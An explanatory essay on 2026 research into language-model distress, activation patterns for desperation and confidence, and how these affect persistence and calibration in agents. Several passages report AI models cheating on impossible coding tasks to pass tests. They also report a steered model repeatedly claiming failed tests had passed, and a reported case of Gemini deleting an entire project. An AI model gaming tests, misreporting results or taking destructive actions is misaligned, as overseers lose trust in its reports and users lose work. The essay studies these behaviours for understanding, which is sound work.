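In August 2025, news outlets reported that Google's Gemini was calling itself a failure when it got stuck, and had in one case deleted an entire project. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders tested nine models for similar behaviour in *Gemma Needs Help* (2026). They gave the models impossible number puzzles and other questions, and rejected every answer for up to eight turns. Another model rated the distress in each response from 0 to 10.

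Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download, scored at least 5 in more than 70% of the eight-turn conversations. Models from other companies did so in less than 1%. Gemma's worst responses included strings of apologies and sad faces, and statements that it was giving up.

The ratings measured emotional language, not forecasts of success. On the impossible puzzles, a prediction of failure was correct. Judging its chances accurately can't have been Gemma's problem there, because a model that calmly concluded that no solution existed would have been at least as accurate.

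Much of the difference in distress between models seems to come from the training that turns them into assistants. Before that training, Gemma, Qwen and the open model OLMo showed similar amounts of distress when continuing the same conversations. The training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two.

Soligo and colleagues reduced Gemma's distress by training it to prefer calm responses in 280 pairs of examples. The share of strongly negative responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, with no drop in scores on maths and reasoning tests. To produce the calm examples, they added reassurance to the prompts, including the line "whether you find a solution or prove it's impossible, both are wins!" This encouraged the model without telling it that it would find a solution.

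When the researchers started the retrained model in the middle of an extremely distressed response, 38% of its continuations were still strongly negative. The maths and reasoning tests didn't require hours of work, so they can't show whether a calmer Gemma would persist longer on a large project.

### Changing a model's internal state

Experiments that alter a model's internal activity can test whether states like distress affect what it does. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotions and identified the pattern of activity that went with each. These patterns don't show that the model feels anything.

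In one coding task with an impossible time limit, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and faded once the cheat had passed the tests. Anthropic's summary of the research (2026) reports that strengthening this pattern made the model cheat more often on such tasks, while strengthening the "calm" pattern made it cheat less. Some of the model's reasoning looked composed even when the "desperate" pattern had been strengthened. These experiments measured cheating, not how likely the model thought it was to succeed.

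In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether belief in success sustains effort. They had models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, that were going well or badly, and used the difference in the model's activity between the two kinds of story to define a "task badness" pattern. This pattern grew stronger as they told the model about more failed tests, up to about ten, but not when they told it that a test had taken more seconds.

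They then subtracted this pattern while Qwen3.6-27B worked on an impossible task from ImpossibleBench. Without the subtraction, the model cheated in 97% of runs. The next table gives the size of the subtraction as a fraction of the overall strength of the model's activity. The last column covers only runs without cheating.

| Amount subtracted | Runs with cheating | Replies to a failed test that pointed out the contradiction |
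|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| 0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

In the honest runs at 0.25, the model kept submitting fixes until it reached the limit, even though it kept pointing out that the tests contradicted each other. It apparently persisted without believing it could succeed. When the researchers added the pattern on another task, the model recognised the contradiction just as often but gave up its honest attempts sooner, and cheating rose from 41% to 87%.

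At 0.5, the model did become optimistic. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after a message that the test had failed. This removed its reason to cheat, but also its reason to keep fixing the code. A check on ordinary tasks would have missed the problem, because believing that a test has passed does no harm when the belief is true, and the model solved the possible version of the same task in all 20 runs.

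Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also split the pattern into two parts, one related to emotions and one to the state of the task. Subtracting the emotional part cut cheating to 33%, while subtracting an equal amount of the task part cut it to 70%. The model's equivalent of a bad mood may therefore matter more than its assessment of the task, and developers might be able to change one while largely preserving the other.

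The evidence has several gaps. The researchers inferred the model's beliefs from what it wrote and never asked it for a probability. Their changes to the pattern were about ten times larger than its natural rise before the model cheated. Subtracting the pattern also reduced cheating in two other models, but had no effect on one of them in a second test, where the instructions didn't make clear what counted as cheating. Continuing to submit honest fixes for an impossible task also isn't useful, since a good engineer would stop and report the contradiction.

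Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, measured stated confidence. They used conversations in which an assistant tries to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and compared the activity of the small model Qwen3-8B before and after the assistant satisfied the rule. The difference gave them a pattern of activity associated with being on the right track, which they strengthened or weakened while the model worked on competition maths problems.

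Strengthening the pattern made the model say more often that its answer would be correct and reconsider its steps less often. Weakening the pattern had the opposite effect. On programming problems, the more confident version wrote shorter solutions with fewer comments, while the less confident one wrote long, rambling explanations.

So belief in success does affect persistence here, but only persistence with one approach. Doubt made the model look for alternatives, and often write more, rather than give up. That gives the model a better chance of recovering if its first approach was wrong, but takes extra time if it was right.

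Jiang and colleagues also found that training could raise this sort of confidence without good reason. They trained models to pick a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a list. When they later told the models to use that word in variable names, the models wrote code with fewer comments, as if they were surer of it, although the word had nothing to do with whether the code worked. This is some evidence that reward can produce confidence as a side effect, even if that confidence doesn't help the models succeed.

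### What developers aim for

Developers generally ask for both accuracy and persistence in their documents. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, which summarises another part of the Mythos Preview system card, lists calibration and not guessing when confidence is low among Anthropic's criteria for honesty. OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes honesty and transparency among its main values.

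Anthropic's constitution for Claude also asks Claude to take responsibility for mistakes without excessive anxiety or perfectionism, and says that Claude's sense of security shouldn't depend on performing well. A person with that attitude could admit to a 22% chance of success and still keep working. These documents state what the training is meant to achieve, but don't show whether it instils that attitude.

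Anthropic warns that training a model to hide its distress could backfire by teaching it to mask its internal states. It suggests including examples of resilience under pressure in the text that models first learn from. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues similarly want models that notice failure without the pressure that comes with it.

### Delegating to agents

An overconfident agent can do harm even if its optimism never changes how it works, because people use its forecasts. Suppose an undetected mistake would cost a company 20, and checking the agent's work costs 5 and would prevent the loss. If the agent reports a 77% chance that the work is correct, the expected loss without a check is 4.6, which is less than the cost of checking, so the company skips the check. If the true chance is 22%, the expected loss is 15.6.

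Correcting an agent's forecasts could make it give up too easily. An agent whose forecasts have always been too high may have learned to quit whenever its forecast drops below, say, 60%. If developers lower its forecasts from 77% to 22% without changing that rule, it will abandon every such task, including those where an attempt costs 1 and the prize is worth 10. This is a realistic worry, since lowering Gemma's internal confidence made it decline far more questions in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. But the 60% rule would be at fault, because with those stakes the agent should keep trying as long as its chance of success is above 10%.

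Developers could therefore train the agent to forecast its chance of success accurately, and set the stopping rule separately, based on the value of success and the cost of each attempt. A user with an urgent problem could tell the agent to continue even at a 5% chance of success, and one with a small budget could tell it to stop at 30%. The agent would also need an acceptable way to report failure, like the exit in ImpossibleBench, so that being told to continue didn't lead it to cheat.

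A rule based on forecasts is little help to an agent if its forecasts don't reliably distinguish promising tasks from hopeless ones, and many models' forecasts still don't. A fixed limit on time or attempts is cruder but safer for such an agent, and it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of its own ability.
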